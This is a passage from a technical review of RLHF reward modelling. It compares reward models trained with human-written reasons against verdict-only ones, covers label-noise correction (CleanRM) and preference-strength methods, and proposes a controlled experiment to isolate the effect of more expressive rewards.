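| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 11.2% |
| **Average** | **52.3%** | **39.4%** | **8.3%** |

The paper's headline gain of 12.92% is the percentage-point gap between the two averages. The policy trained with reasons won 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Its responses were shorter than the other policy's, so a preference for long answers doesn't explain the result.

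All four judges favoured the policy trained on richer rewards, but the gap ranges from 5 to 23 points. On a benchmark of this size, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 5 points. The judges saw the same responses, so much of the variation must come from differences in their standards. GPT-5 mini helped train the reward model by comparing its critiques with human ones, which could have biased GPT-5.1, from the same developer, towards the policy. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro, from a different developer, favoured the policy by even more.

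Wang, Liu and colleagues ran the second test with larger models. They gave Qwen-30B-A3B-Base a little supervised training and then ran GRPO for 90 steps with each reward model. Their Arena-Hard v2 results separate difficult prompts from creative writing:

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| Verdict only | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Reasons and verdict | 21.2% | 69.1% |

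The reported intervals are about ±2 points. They overlap on hard prompts but are well apart on creative writing. They don't include variation between training runs, because each kind of training was run only once. On both kinds of prompt, training with the verdict-only reward model produced about three-quarters of the improvement.

Wang, Liu and colleagues think creative writing gained more because its prompts often contain requirements that are easy to miss, such as a word limit or an element that the story must include. If so, the gain came from handling subtle comparisons well. This is plausible, but they did not score the policies' responses on those requirements separately. Part of the 7-point lead may instead come from the baseline getting worse. Training on verdicts alone lowered the reward model's agreement with human reasons about creative writing from 24% to 17%, while training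 with reasons left it almost unchanged.

Both reward models in each test write reasons, so a more expressive output alone cannot explain the improvement. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, the tournament used only the verdicts, so the human reasons improved the policy by making those verdicts more accurate (73.8% against 71.3% on HelpSteer3). The reasons add information about the same pairs, so a fair comparison would be with a reward model trained on as many additional verdicts as the same money could buy. Using the reasons costs little when annotators already write them to check their own work, as they did for HelpSteer3.

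Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested the written critiques themselves. They used the better reward model to select two responses to each prompt, had each reward model criticise them, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a new response guided only by the critiques. The selected responses and the editor were the same, so only the critiques differed. With critiques from the reward model trained on reasons, the final answers solved 87.2% of the programming problems in HumanEval+, compared with 82.3% with the other model's critiques. On the mathematics problems in MATH500, they solved 68.4% and 67.0% respectively. The programming gain is eight problems out of 164. This is fairly direct evidence that better reasons are useful, but the test improved individual answers and did not train a policy.

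### How much cleaner labels can do

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of noise removal with an ordinary single score. They trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety labels, after keeping 5% of the labels clean and deliberately corrupting the rest. The chance of corruption varied from response to response. CleanRM uses the clean labels to estimate these chances and corrects the loss accordingly. The team then trained two policies with GRPO and measured their safety on three benchmarks:

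| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no correction | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-8B, best rival method | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B, CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no correction | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best rival method | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CleanRM | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

These gains are large, and none of them comes from a richer reward. SelectiveRM, a rival method that used no clean labels, achieved between 43% and 64% of CleanRM's improvement with Qwen3-8B. If a more expressive reward model is also less sensitive to bad labels, its policy could improve for that reason alone.

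CleanRM's gains may be smaller with real labels, because Pan and colleagues created the noise themselves and knew that each corrupted label had a correct version. Disputed comparisons have no correct label. One of the paper's examples compares a reply offering practical help with one offering empathy. It treats the practical reply as truly better and votes for the empathetic one as noise. A method that corrects those votes adopts the preference of whoever wrote the clean labels.

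### Preference strength in a simulated robot

*ResponseRank* tests more directly whether information about preference strength helps. Its control experiment used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simulated bodies. The true reward was known, so the researchers could generate a preference for each pair of movements and set its strength to the difference in true reward. They trained one reward model on preferences alone and another on preferences and strength, then trained agents against each without collecting further comparisons.

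The agents trained with strength information performed better. The researchers suggest this is because the learned reward had a better shape than the Bradley–Terry one, which fits the earlier argument that policy training depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Only the strength information was added, so the comparison isolates its effect. But the strengths came from the true reward with controlled noise, whereas people may use "much better" inconsistently, and simulated movement is very different from open-ended writing.

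*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes collecting preference strength without asking annotators for a number. Annotators look at two comparisons, which can involve different prompts, and mark which preference is stronger. If they prefer A to B more strongly than C to D, training uses the gap between the reward model's current scores for C and D as the margin for A over B. The margin therefore tends to be larger when the preference between C and D is clearer. Training treats the margin as fixed during each update, so the reward model can't lower the loss by shrinking the gap between C and D.

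### An experiment that would isolate expressiveness

A good experiment would collect the most detailed labels once and derive the simpler versions by discarding information. Annotators would choose a winner or a tie, mark the strength of their preference and give a reason. Researchers could train one single-score model on the winners alone, another with ties and strength, and a third model that predicts the distribution of answers. All three would use the same pairs, annotators and base model. A fourth model, with a single score and trained on as many winner-only labels as the same budget would buy, would show whether the detail was worth paying for.

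A second variable is the share of hard pairs, which could be set to none or half while the total number of pairs stays fixed. Close, subtle and disputed pairs should be tested separately, because a tie label should help with close pairs but not when an annotator has missed an error. If a richer reward helps with hard pairs, its advantage should grow with their share of the training data. If the advantage is just as large without any hard pairs, something else is probably responsible.

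Malik and colleagues' results suggest building every reward model from the policy's own lineage and including the policy's training prompts in its training data, so that a mismatch between reward model and policy doesn't hide the effect of richer rewards. Different reward forms also produce scores on different scales, so the same β would let some policies move further from their starting point than others. The researchers should therefore tune β separately for each reward form or compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

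When the reward model outputs a spread as well as a mean, a useful control is to shuffle the spreads among the responses to each prompt and leave the means unchanged. A policy penalized using the real spreads should do better than one penalized using the shuffled spreads. If it doesn't, the spread contains no useful information about which responses to avoid. An ensemble of five reward models should also be compared with a single reward model that takes as much compute to train and run.

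The judges should be people, or at least models that had no part in labelling the data. For subtle comparisons, they need enough time or a checker that can find the error. For disputed comparisons, an overall win rate is misleading. Suppose 60% of users rate the warm reply 4 and the rest rate it 1, while everyone rates a compromise 2.7. The warm reply has the higher mean, 2.8, but a penalty of 0.4 standard deviations lowers its score to 2.2, so the policy would learn the compromise. Most users would then be less satisfied, while the minority would be much more satisfied. Reporting each group's ratings separately would show this.

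The test also needs many judgements to detect a small difference. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split, it needs about 800 independent judgements, and for a 52% win rate it needs about 4,900. Each version also needs several training runs, because collecting more judgements of one policy doesn't measure how much another run would differ.

A smaller version would need no new reward model. Researchers could train the same policy with DRM's mean, with its mean minus a multiple of the spread, and with the shuffled spreads. The runs would differ only in how they use the distribution, which the existing PPO comparison didn't test.
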